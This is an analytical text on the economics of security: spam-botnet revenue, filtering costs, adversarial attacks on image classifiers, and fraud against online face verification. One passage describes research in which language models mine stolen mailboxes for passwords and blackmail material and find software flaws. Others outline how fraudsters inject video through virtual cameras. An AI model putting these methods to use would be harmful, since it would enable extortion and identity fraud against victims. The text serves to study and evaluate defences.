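The 28 purchases came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages and $7.86 of revenue per million.

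Anyone who hired a spammer would have lost money at that rate. Delivery was priced at just under $80 per million messages, so sending enough messages to make one $98 sale would have cost nearly $1,000. The advertiser would have kept only about half of the $98, since online pharmacies typically paid commissions of 40 to 50 per cent. Kanich and colleagues concluded that hired delivery would have had to be about 20 times cheaper to be profitable.

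The researchers think Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, on machines they already controlled, so another million messages cost them almost nothing. The spam went to virtually the same mix of addresses as the messages that spread Storm to new computers, which only the owners had reason to send. The relays handled about 1.5 per cent of the network. Scaling up from that share, the researchers estimated that the campaign would have brought in around $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. The higher rate comes to about $3.5 million a year, of which the spammers might have kept $1.75 million. A security specialist at IBM had put the revenue at "millions and millions of dollars every day".

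These estimates are based on only 28 people who clicked to pay and were never charged, and Kanich and colleagues warn against using their conversion rate in any other context. But even if the true revenue were ten times higher, it would only about equal the price of hired delivery.

A filter reduces the spammer's revenue in proportion to the mail it stops. If filters had blocked half of the messages that were still getting through, the Storm botnet would have earned $3.93 per million messages sent instead of $7.86. Filters alone seldom deterred spammers, because a sender whose costs are close to zero can recover that loss by sending twice as many messages, and spammers did respond to better filters by sending more.

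Defences that made spam more expensive to send were a useful complement to filters. Many mail servers refuse messages from computers on shared blacklists of known spam sources. Of the machines in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on one major blacklist. Those not on it at first but added later were listed after a median of 1.5 hours. Spammers had to keep hijacking new computers, and Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm's recruitment messages could add between 3,500 and 8,500 a day.

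### The cost to everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of revenue therefore came with an externality of about $100 in costs to other people. A 2012 draft of the paper put the ratio of social cost to private gain at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars.

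The revenue estimate builds on studies by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. The cost estimate includes about $6.5 billion for filtering software, extra servers and the staff who run them, a figure that draws on earlier work by a research firm. The rest, nearly $14 billion, is the value of the time readers lose. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British campaign against unsolicited advertising, reconstructed how that figure was calculated. If 1.2 per cent of 90 billion daily spam messages reach an inbox, readers delete 1.08 billion a day. At five seconds per message and $25 per hour of readers' time, that comes to $13.7 billion a year.

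Stop Junk Mail objected that this estimate applies American wages to spam worldwide, and that people would not have spent those few seconds working anyway. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), thought one second per message was more realistic, which cuts the cost of readers' time to $2.8 billion. Gans also noted that some of the $6.5 billion is income for security firms. This objection is weaker, because only the firms' profits are a pure transfer, while their engineers could have been doing other work.

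At one second per message, the total falls to $9.3 billion and the ratio to about 47 to 1. If only a quarter of the messages went to Americans, the ratio is still about 36 to 1. The figure of 100 is unreliable, but spam plainly cost other people far more than it earned.

Attackers' earnings are therefore a poor guide to the value of defence. On these rough figures, Americans spent more than 30 times as much on filtering as spammers took in worldwide, and the filtering was probably still well worth the money. Rao and Reiley calculated that without filters people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They did not take that number literally, since people would stop using email before the cost got that high. Gans suggested treating the spending as the price of a mail system in which strangers can write to each other.

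### Why mail providers paid

Spam creates a large externality, since spammers don't bear the harm it does. Most of that harm falls on readers, but their mail providers can stop spam and would lose customers if they didn't. Providers therefore bear part of the loss, which gives them a reason to pay for protection.

Users can also judge a spam filter themselves, because they see the spam it misses and can usually report it with a button. Wrongly blocked messages are harder to notice, because people rarely learn about good mail that never arrived. Providers dealt with this by blocking only mail that the filter rated as almost certainly spam and putting doubtful messages in a junk folder, where users could look for them.

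Filtering is also much cheaper per user at a large provider. If a good filter costs $10 million a year to maintain, a provider with 200 million accounts pays 5 cents per account, and one with 100,000 accounts pays $100. A large provider's filter also learns faster. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 reports a spam message and the filter needs 50 reports to recognise it. If the message is sent to 10 million accounts, the filter can stop it after about 50,000 deliveries and protect the other 99.5 per cent. A company with 2,000 mailboxes would get about two reports, too few for its filter to recognise the message before the campaign ended.

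Of every million pharmacy spam messages sent to Kanich and colleagues' test accounts, about 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filtering device in a university department, set slightly looser than the default, let through about 1,310. The researchers cautioned against ranking the services on one campaign. They also found many smaller mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

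Reiley and Rao wrote that these economies of scale helped to concentrate email in a few companies. Gans agreed that Yahoo, Microsoft and Google had large market shares because their filters were good and improved with size. Most people never bought a spam filter, because it came with the mailbox, so much of the spending on filters never appeared as sales of security products. Each provider could use one filter for all its mailboxes, so the number of mailboxes could keep growing without a matching rise in spending.

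A provider with a better filter than its rivals has little reason to want spam to disappear. Gans made this point about the large mail companies and, more strongly, about security firms, which he compared to arms dealers. Rao and Reiley favoured measures against the few banks that processed payments for spam-advertised goods. Such measures would have helped every mail provider, so each had a reason to leave the work to others.

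A large enough company may still pay for a benefit that it has to share. In March 2011, Microsoft, the drug company Pfizer, the security firm FireEye and researchers at the University of Washington traced the servers that controlled Rustock, the largest spam network on record, and obtained court orders to seize them. Rustock had infected over a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day. Worldwide spam fell by a third at the time of the seizure. Microsoft ran one of the largest mail services, and spam undermined drug companies' legitimate marketing, so both could expect to recover part of the cost.

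Providers also had to stop spammers from using their own services to send mail. In 2011, Yahoo received about 2.5 million requests for new accounts a day, closed a quarter of them immediately and closed another quarter within a week. Many sites asked new users to read distorted letters that software could not read. Spammers then hired people in low-wage countries to read them. The advertised price of this work fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009, so a spammer who needed one puzzle per account paid almost a cent per account at first and later a tenth of a cent.

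### When each victim gets a different attack

Storm sent the same offer to everyone because writing to each person individually would have cost far more than $7.86 per million messages. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models remove this constraint. The paper describes the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing the attack. Tailoring an attack used to take human labour, so criminals had to choose between a careful attack on one rich target and a crude attack on millions of people, but a language model can now do the tailoring.

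Most of the demonstrations concern what happens after a criminal breaks into someone's computer. Criminals usually use ransomware to encrypt the victim's files, then demand payment to restore them. Every victim gets the same demand, including those who have backups. A program that could read the files might find something the victim would pay much more to protect.

Carlini and colleagues compared a conventional tool for finding sensitive data with a language model on half a million emails from 150 Enron employees. The conventional tool identified slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 per cent of what it flagged was correct. The language model found over 600, with more than 95 per cent correct. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable language models cost roughly $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the model was worth using if a stolen password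 sold for more than 40 cents.

They then gave a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people the employee wrote to. From the tone and subject of many messages, the model inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Processing the whole collection this way would cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. That is too much to spend on every hijacked computer if few owners have a secret they would pay to keep. But the cost was falling quickly. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models in the password test, cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 did at launch, and was better at the task. Models have become still cheaper and more capable since.

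Tailored spam must succeed far more often than Storm's spam did to break even. If a language model writes personal messages for a tenth of a cent each, or $1,000 per million, a spammer who keeps $50 per sale needs one sale for every 50,000 messages, about 250 times Storm's rate. A fraudster who makes $2,000 per victim needs one victim in 2 million messages, about six times Storm's rate. Cheap tailoring is therefore likely to change fraud and extortion well before it changes advertisements for pills. Carlini and colleagues suggest that malicious software could imitate a victim's writing style in messages to the victim's contacts, but they did not build such an attack.

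A message like that would weaken some of the advantages that made spam filtering work. Storm already varied its wording automatically, so filters have long coped with messages that are not identical. But if the offer, the story and the supposed sender all differ between recipients, one user's report is less useful for identifying the next message. Large providers would still have other evidence, such as the sending computer, the age of the account and the destination of any link. Barth and colleagues' condition that no single attack is catastrophic could also fail, since an attacker who reads a private mailbox once may learn enough to ruin its owner. The provider may not lose a customer over blackmail that began with an infected laptop.

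The same change in costs could make small software products worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, which are add-ons, with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported weaknesses in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. The run cost $270, or $90 for each severe weakness, not counting the researchers' time. They considered this too expensive for criminals at the time because each extension had so few users. Only one of the developers they notified replied, and that developer fixed the problem.

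## Attacks on image classifiers, and why few firms bought defences

Image classifiers, which label the contents of pictures, had far fewer real attackers than spam filters did. Researchers wrote thousands of papers about attacking them, but few people stood to gain from an attack, and most firms that used the classifiers bought no defence.

### Tiny changes and a flood of research

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network, the type of model behind modern image recognition, mislabel it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and people often cannot tell it from the original.

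The usual way to make one starts with the model's gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error. In the simplest method, the attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error:

altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient)

The changes work because they all push the classifier's score in the same direction. Suppose a simple classifier scores a picture by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, by either +1 or −1 and adding up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction moves the score by about 1, because most of the changes cancel out. If each change is instead chosen to push the score the same way, the score moves by 100.

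Researchers proposed many defences, and other researchers soon broke them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of the nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year, before the conference met. The broken defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness, so standard attack software failed and the models looked robust. A firm that picked one of the nine at random would probably have chosen a defence that researchers could already beat.

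The research kept growing. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) cited a list of more than 3,500 papers on the subject. Governments paid for some of this work. In 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) to fund defences meant to work against whole classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences that IBM had started, so a company with capable engineers could test its models without buying anything. Robust Intelligence, one of the first start-ups to sell tests and protection for machine-learning models, also opened in 2019.

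Much of the research was hard for a firm to use. Academics usually measured robustness as the percentage of altered test images that a model still labelled correctly, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that it was unclear what this measure meant for working products. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues write in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) that researchers began with isolated models and restricted attackers, hoping to extend their solutions later to complete systems and unrestricted attackers. After a decade, they had achieved little on real systems.

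### What firms told researchers

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, speaking at each to a machine-learning developer and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently because it includes three government bodies that did not answer clearly.

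An organisation that lacks a tool may not be willing to pay for one. Only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large companies or government bodies. Demand in the wider economy was probably even weaker, since 22 of the 28 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and banking, where security matters more than usual.

Firms also worried about different attacks than researchers did. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. Only two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical ones, such as stickers on road signs. Many security analysts assumed that machine-learning software from large companies already resisted attacks. One organisation that rented its machine learning from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle robustness.

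*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with AI, mostly in companies. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3 per cent, said that someone had got around one of their AI systems or workflows. When asked for details, only five described attacks on the machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

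Three of the five reports concerned misleading inputs. In one, job-seekers gamed a recruitment system. In the other two, self-driving vehicles misread images, though the people who reported these cases doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining two reports concerned poisoning. In one of them, workers who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Nobody in the survey clearly described a deliberate attack on an image classifier.

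Half of the participants thought an attack in the next 12 months unlikely. Those who dismissed the threat of misleading inputs usually said that outsiders could not reach the data, that the attack did not apply to their product, or that nobody would bother. Organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced an incident, expected one, or had more experience of running AI. Company size made no significant difference. The measures included documentation and incident response plans, so having them is evidence that a firm took the threat seriously, but not that it bought anything.

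In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing site, to find out why defences were so rare. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release. Machine-learning and security teams seldom talked to each other, and it was often unclear whose job it was to defend the model.

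Customers did not ask for protection either. Participants said that clients and managers set many of their projects' requirements and probably knew nothing about such attacks. One participant had earned security certificates only because large clients wanted to see them. Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that covered attacks on machine learning, so a client who cared about them had no standard proof to ask for. Only one participant recalled being assigned work that involved such attacks. That participant worked in defence intelligence, where the team saw them "all the time".

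*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much smaller study. It recruited some of its 12 professionals at a 2023 conference. Five of the 12 had found security weaknesses in machine-learning projects. People with training or work experience in security worried more about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. About two-thirds thought security measures could affect a model's accuracy. The academic half of the study tested a teaching game on 15 students and provides little evidence about demand.

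These surveys cannot prove that attacks were rare, because none of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, and firms seldom find attacks without monitoring. But firms that reported or expected attacks did more to protect themselves, which suggests that demand was low partly because few firms had noticed a loss.

### Easier ways to attack

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that researchers had been studying the wrong attacker. The team came from universities, Meta, Norton's research group and Robust Intelligence. Their evidence included 100 phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, and the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. They concluded that real attackers use simple tactics to beat machine learning, and they found none who had computed gradients.

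The argument is more convincing because one author worked for Robust Intelligence, which had a commercial reason to emphasise sophisticated attacks. Firms still need protection, since a simple attack can do as much damage as a sophisticated one. But the argument is a reason to test and protect the whole system rather than buy a model that resists tiny changes to pixels.

An attacker without gradients can also find weaknesses by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker follows much the same procedure as one with gradients, but tries random changes and keeps the best. This should take more attempts, because gradients show which changes matter most. A firm that lets people query its system for free and without limit therefore has reason to worry even if nobody outside knows how its model works.

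*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most firms should keep their undefended models and rely on ordinary controls. A firm can require a credit card before it lets anyone use the system, which raises the cost of an attack. It can retrain the model every few months, so an attack built against the old version may stop working. It can also digitally sign its training data and labels to reveal later tampering.

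Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of the model's answers by hand. A firm could then estimate how often it faces attacks, which few firms seem to know. If careful checks of 1,000 random answers find no attacks, the share of all answers that involve attacks is probably below 0.3 per cent.

Many published attacks also have an easier alternative. Someone able to alter a medical scan without detection could more easily alter the written diagnosis. A printed pattern on a hat can stop a face-recognition system from recognising the wearer, but the pattern is so conspicuous that a guard may notice it. Attacks also succeed much less often when the attacker knows less about the model. Raff and colleagues cite a test in which attacks built with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for those built with full knowledge.

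A review of eight publicised cases found robust models most useful when thieves have already stolen a firm's model or its training data, or when the firm gives customers a copy of the model that an attacker can take apart.

The case for ordinary controls weakens as conventional security improves. Raff and colleagues accept that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way into a system, and they advise firms to include robustness in their long-term plans. Their controls also suit some systems better than others. A company that sells predictions to other businesses can identify its customers, but the operator of a camera in a public place cannot control who walks past.

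### When a robust model pays

Adversarial training can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. Samsinger and colleagues give the example of an image model whose accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Two other defences they mention reduced accuracy by 5.6 and 8 percentage points. A firm that faces few attacks can therefore lose more from using a defence than from the attacks.

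Suppose an undefended model labels 95 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly but mislabels every picture altered by an attacker. A defended model labels 87 per cent of unaltered pictures and 55 per cent of altered ones correctly. If 100 of every 1,000 pictures are altered, the undefended model labels 855 correctly and the defended one 838. If 200 are altered, the undefended model labels 760 correctly and the defended one 806.

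The two models do equally well when the hostile share of inputs is

a / (a + r)

where a is the accuracy lost on honest inputs and r is the accuracy gained on hostile ones. Here that is 8/(8 + 55), or about 12.7 per cent. For the model in their example, Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even point at about 17 per cent. Raff and colleagues make a more generous assumption, that the defended model handles hostile inputs as well as honest ones, which lowers the threshold in the example to 8.4 per cent. Even on that assumption, if 1 per cent of inputs are hostile, a defence for a model with 95 per cent accuracy is worthwhile only if accuracy stays above 94.05 per cent.

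This comparison treats all mistakes as equally expensive. Raff and colleagues point out that a bank can often recover money lent by mistake to an ordinary borrower, while a fraudster may have moved the money to a country that will not help recover it. The threshold falls quickly as successful attacks become more expensive than ordinary mistakes.

| Cost of a successful attack compared with an ordinary mistake | Hostile share of inputs at which the defended model breaks even |
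|---|---|
| The same | 12.7% |
| 10 times as high | 1.4% |
| 100 times as high | 0.15% |

A bank that loses 100 times as much to a fraudster as to an ordinary mistake should use the defended model even if only one application in 500 is hostile. A photo-sorting app that loses the same amount from an attack as from an ordinary mistake should not use it even if one picture in ten is hostile.

The extra cost of training raises the threshold further. Suppose a firm labels a million pictures a year, 20 per cent of them hostile, and each mistake costs $1. The defended model prevents 46,000 mistakes a year, so it is worth buying only if the extra training costs less than $46,000 a year. If the firm retrains every three months, it can spend at most $11,500 extra each time. A firm with 100 million pictures could spend 100 times as much on the same training, so large users have more reason to buy a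 robust model, just as large mail providers had more reason to maintain a good spam filter.

Samsinger and colleagues also let the attacker decide whether to attack. As in Ebel and Mitra's game, the attacker gives up only when another attempt is not worth its cost. The defended model in the example still fails on 45 per cent of hostile inputs, which is too often to deter attackers whose attempts cost little. The defence therefore reduces the damage but does not stop the attacks.

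The firm's decision then depends mainly on what share of its inputs an attacker can control. If that share is 1 per cent and all mistakes are equally harmful, the firm should keep the undefended model even though the attacker never stops attacking. Samsinger and colleagues think shares this low are realistic. Their analysis assumes that both models cost the same to train, so it understates the case against the defended one.

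The same calculation helps explain why mail providers paid for protection and most users of image classifiers did not. Most email was spam, and much of it came from people trying to get past the filter, but a factory camera that checks parts for defects may never be shown an image designed to fool it.

### Where demand appeared

Makers of antivirus software had better reasons to buy robustness, because their customers expect protection from criminals who profit when a malicious file gets through. In 2019, researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to recognise malicious files. They found a list that the product used to avoid blocking legitimate programs. When they added text from that list to malicious files, the product classified them as safe. Spammers had used the same trick by adding innocent words to their messages.

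Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in this case, and report that Cylance's fix included it. Anyone could buy the product and experiment on it in private, so the company could not limit the number of attempts. A defence designed for this one task can also be cheaper and stronger than a general one. In one design, extra content can raise a file's suspicion score but never lower it, so harmless padding does not help the attacker. Even so, criminals can often get past antivirus software more easily with cheap "packing" tools, which disguise a file's contents and require no knowledge of the model.

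In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, people at IT security companies were significantly more worried about misleading inputs than other participants. Raff and colleagues see the strongest case for robust models in governments, banks, and firms that supply models to many other companies. Hospitals have large sums at stake but faced few attacks using misleading inputs, because criminals could make more from them with ransomware. Face verification is the clearest exception to the lack of demand for defences among image systems, since fooling it can give a fraudster direct access to money.

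Network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in an organisation's traffic, may need less protection than antivirus software. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that outsiders usually cannot see a detector's answers, so they cannot refine an attack by trial and error. Any change they make to the traffic must also leave the attack working. In the paper's experiments, regular retraining on recent data made attacks less effective, even without adversarial training. Firms already retrain these detectors to keep up with changes in traffic, so they may get some robustness at no extra cost.

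In a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), the same researchers tested about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors. Small networks that used fewer features of the traffic resisted attacks better than larger, adversarially trained ones, and took less time to train. The tests covered one dataset and three related types of attack, so the result may not hold more widely. If it does, a firm can get protection by choosing a simpler model instead of buying a defence.

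Cheaper computing has reduced one of the two drawbacks of a robust model, the expense of training it. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000, and say that a robust version can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. At 100 times, a model that normally costs $1,000 to train would cost $100,000, which rules out the robust version for many firms. The added expense hardly matters for small models. The intrusion detectors took between 7 and 37 seconds to train, so even a thousandfold increase would mean about ten hours for the slowest.

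Even if computing were free, the defended model in the earlier example would break even only when 12.7 per cent of inputs were hostile, because it would still be less accurate on ordinary pictures. More computing improves accuracy indirectly, by letting researchers train larger models on millions of artificial pictures. By 2024, the best models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, correctly classified about 93 per cent of ordinary pictures and more than 70 per cent of altered ones. Compared with an undefended model that is 95 per cent accurate, such a model breaks even when a little under 3 per cent of inputs are hostile. These scores come from a standard set of small photographs, and a firm's own pictures may be harder to classify.

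Cheaper computing also helps attackers, because they can try more changes for the same money. In the 2025 test of a malware detector, trying more changes at each step made the attack more successful, but only up to a point, because the attacker had already used the gradient to find the most useful ones. An attacker who has to guess without the gradient probably gains more from extra attempts.

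## Fraud against face verification

Banks and government agencies that check people's faces online buy protection for their image classifiers, but most firms that use image classifiers never have. Someone who fraudulently gets past such a check can open an account or collect a public payment in another person's name. Criminals have made money this way since at least 2018.

### How the check works and how people cheat it

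To open a bank account online, a customer usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. One program checks whether the document is genuine, another compares the selfie with the photo on it, and a third, called liveness detection, checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. Passive liveness detection analyses only the picture or video. Active liveness detection also requires an action, such as blinking or turning the head.

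In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a face on a tablet or a silicone mask. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds the app a prepared video through a virtual camera, a program that the phone or computer treats as a real camera. Software that checks for the edge of a photo or the glare of a screen misses this, because there is no photo or screen. Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, said in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best liveness detection easily recognises a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

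### The Shanghai invoice fraud

In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai announced that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, for issuing false tax invoices. The pair had been getting past the face check on a government tax platform since 2018. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes the method, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the steps in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

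The fraudsters bought identity details and high-definition face photos on an online black market and registered tax accounts in those people's names. They also bought cheap phones, a modified version of the Android operating system and a virtual camera app. Other software turned each photo into a video in which the face nodded, blinked and opened its mouth. These movements would have satisfied any check that asked the user to nod or blink. During the check, the tax platform received the video without the phone's camera ever starting.

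The pair then issued invoices through a shell company. Chinese businesses use official invoices as proof of purchase, so a false one can help a company claim costs it never had. The invoices had a total face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), but clients pay only a fraction of that for false invoices. According to the newspaper, the scheme made millions of yuan. If clients paid 1 per cent, the pair would have collected 5 million yuan, or about $760,000.

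The larger figure has spread anyway. MITRE's catalogue lists the pair as having collected $77 million, and a MITRE fact sheet (2023) describes the sum as losses. The tax that clients avoided probably lies between the two amounts. Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, reports that the case ended in jail sentences for two people and fines of up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800).

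### What an attack costs

Nobody has published the Shanghai pair's expenses, but *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, lists black-market prices of $5 for a document photo with a good headshot, $300 for video-making software with lessons, and $250 for a prepared phone. It also mentions two young men who got past a local bank's face check in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts. At the listed prices, 76 accounts would cost about $930, or $12 each.

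Other reports give similar prices. Splaitor's *China's Facial Recognition System*, a weak source that credits the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, puts false identities at 30 to 250 yuan each ($5 to $38). BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes another Chinese case, in which three people paid a dealer's group 50 to 100 yuan per photo and made videos of the faces nodding and blinking.

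These attackers bought kits and needed little technical skill, which fits Apruzzese and colleagues' conclusion that real attackers use simple tactics. By contrast, MITRE's red team once fooled a commercial face-identification service by training a stand-in model, using it to compute a misleading pattern, and printing the pattern.

From October 2020 to December 2021, an American fraudster filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, which used the company ID.me to verify claimants. He obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The face comparison worked correctly, since both pictures showed the same man, but the document check accepted the forged licences. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid at least $3.4 million. In May 2023 he was sentenced to six years and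 nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

That comes to about $18,900 for each claim he filed, including the failures. If a fraudster uses up one $5 identity per attempt and a success is worth $18,900, the check would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 3,800 to make fraud unprofitable. The fraudster's time and the risk of prison also discourage fraud, but the few dollars spent on stolen data do not. An agency paying out such sums therefore needs other controls, such as checking whether many claims send money to the same few addresses.

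### What independent tests found

In 2023, NIST invited developers to submit passive liveness software for testing. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 prototypes from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. They measured how often the software missed attacks and how often it rejected genuine users, two errors that trade off against each other as they do for guardrails. The table gives the best result any prototype achieved against each kind of impersonation.

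| Kind of fake | Attacks missed when the software rejects 1% of genuine users | Genuine users rejected when the software misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

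NIST named only the kinds of fake that several developers could detect well, partly to keep developers from tuning their software to the test. The silicone-mask test used only 207 images, so a program that missed none of them could still miss about 1.4 per cent of such attacks.

The right setting depends on what a successful fraud costs. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 honest applications and 1,000 fraudulent ones, all using the type 4 fake, and each wrongly rejected customer costs $20 in staff time. With the convenient setting, the bank rejects 1,000 honest customers and lets in 130 fraudsters. With the secure setting, it rejects 20,000 honest customers and lets in 10 fraudsters. The secure setting costs $380,000 more in staff time and stops 120 more frauds, so it saves money only if each fraud costs the bank more than about $3,200. Ngan and colleagues recommend the secure setting for access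 to bank accounts and the convenient one where fraud is rare or does little damage, as at automated border gates.

The summed scores of four of the more accurate programs outperformed the best single program on every kind of impersonation. A bank with a lot at stake may therefore do better using several sellers' products than the market leader's alone.

The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial systems, and its results vary even more. In an earlier round, described in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, four liveness systems stopped every attack, while one failed on 88 per cent of screens and printouts. The median error rate was 2 per cent. The department's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally tested each step of the identity check separately.

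Matching a selfie to a document was the strongest step, and ten of the 16 systems met the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Document checking was the weakest. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven systems met the security target and that none was robust. Better liveness detection would not have stopped the man in the wigs, so an agency facing that kind of fraud should spend any additional money on document checks first.

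Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active liveness detection systems and one of the 12 passive ones met at least the minimum standard for stopping attacks. The successful passive system missed 1.7 per cent of attacks, rejected under 0.5 per cent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. One active system missed 3.3 per cent of attacks, rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another stopped every attack but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users.

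The department published these results under code names, and some of the successful sellers then identified themselves. Paravision made the passive system and Idemia Public Security the slower active one. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies Identy.io as the maker of the system that stopped every attack. The sellers that did badly stayed anonymous, so a buyer cannot tell them from sellers that never took part. A bank can still ask every bidder for its code name and be wary of any that refuses.

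### What a certificate tells a buyer

Sellers can also pay an accredited laboratory, one whose competence an outside body has checked, to test their product. For presentation attacks, the laboratory follows the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, which sets out how to run the test and report errors. Laboratories offer several levels of test, and the higher levels cover attackers with more time, money and skill.

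A level therefore roughly indicates the attacker's budget. A buyer can compare that budget with what a fraudster would gain, which is much more useful than a seller's assurance that its product is secure. The seller pays for one test, and every customer can use the result. If a test cost $50,000 and the product had 100 customers, each would in effect pay $500 for evidence it could hardly afford to gather alone.

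For years, there was no common test for defences against injected video. The Shanghai fraud began in 2018, but the European specification for such tests, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), was not approved until October 2024. During those six years, a product could pass every presentation test and still accept a video from a virtual camera. ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* notes that, without a shared method, sellers had no consistent way to test their defences against these attacks.

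The American laboratory iBeta began selling tests against the specification in 2026. Its staff explain the scoring in *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a Biometric Update post that iBeta sponsored. Each attack earns points for factors such as the time and expertise it requires. The middle level, "Substantial", covers attacks worth up to 39 points, by one iBeta manager's recollection, and includes virtual webcams. The top level, "High", goes up to 49 and includes replacing the video deep inside a phone's operating system. Attacks lose points as they become easier, so an attack that counts as High today may later count as Substantial, and buyers need to know when a product passed as well as at what level.

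This scoring could overstate how hard an attack is for criminals. Developing a modified phone takes expertise, but Wang found prepared phones on sale for $250. Once a specialist sells a working kit, the buyer needs only money and some lessons. If the points reflect the work of building an attack from scratch, a product certified against skilled attackers may face unskilled ones using the same methods.

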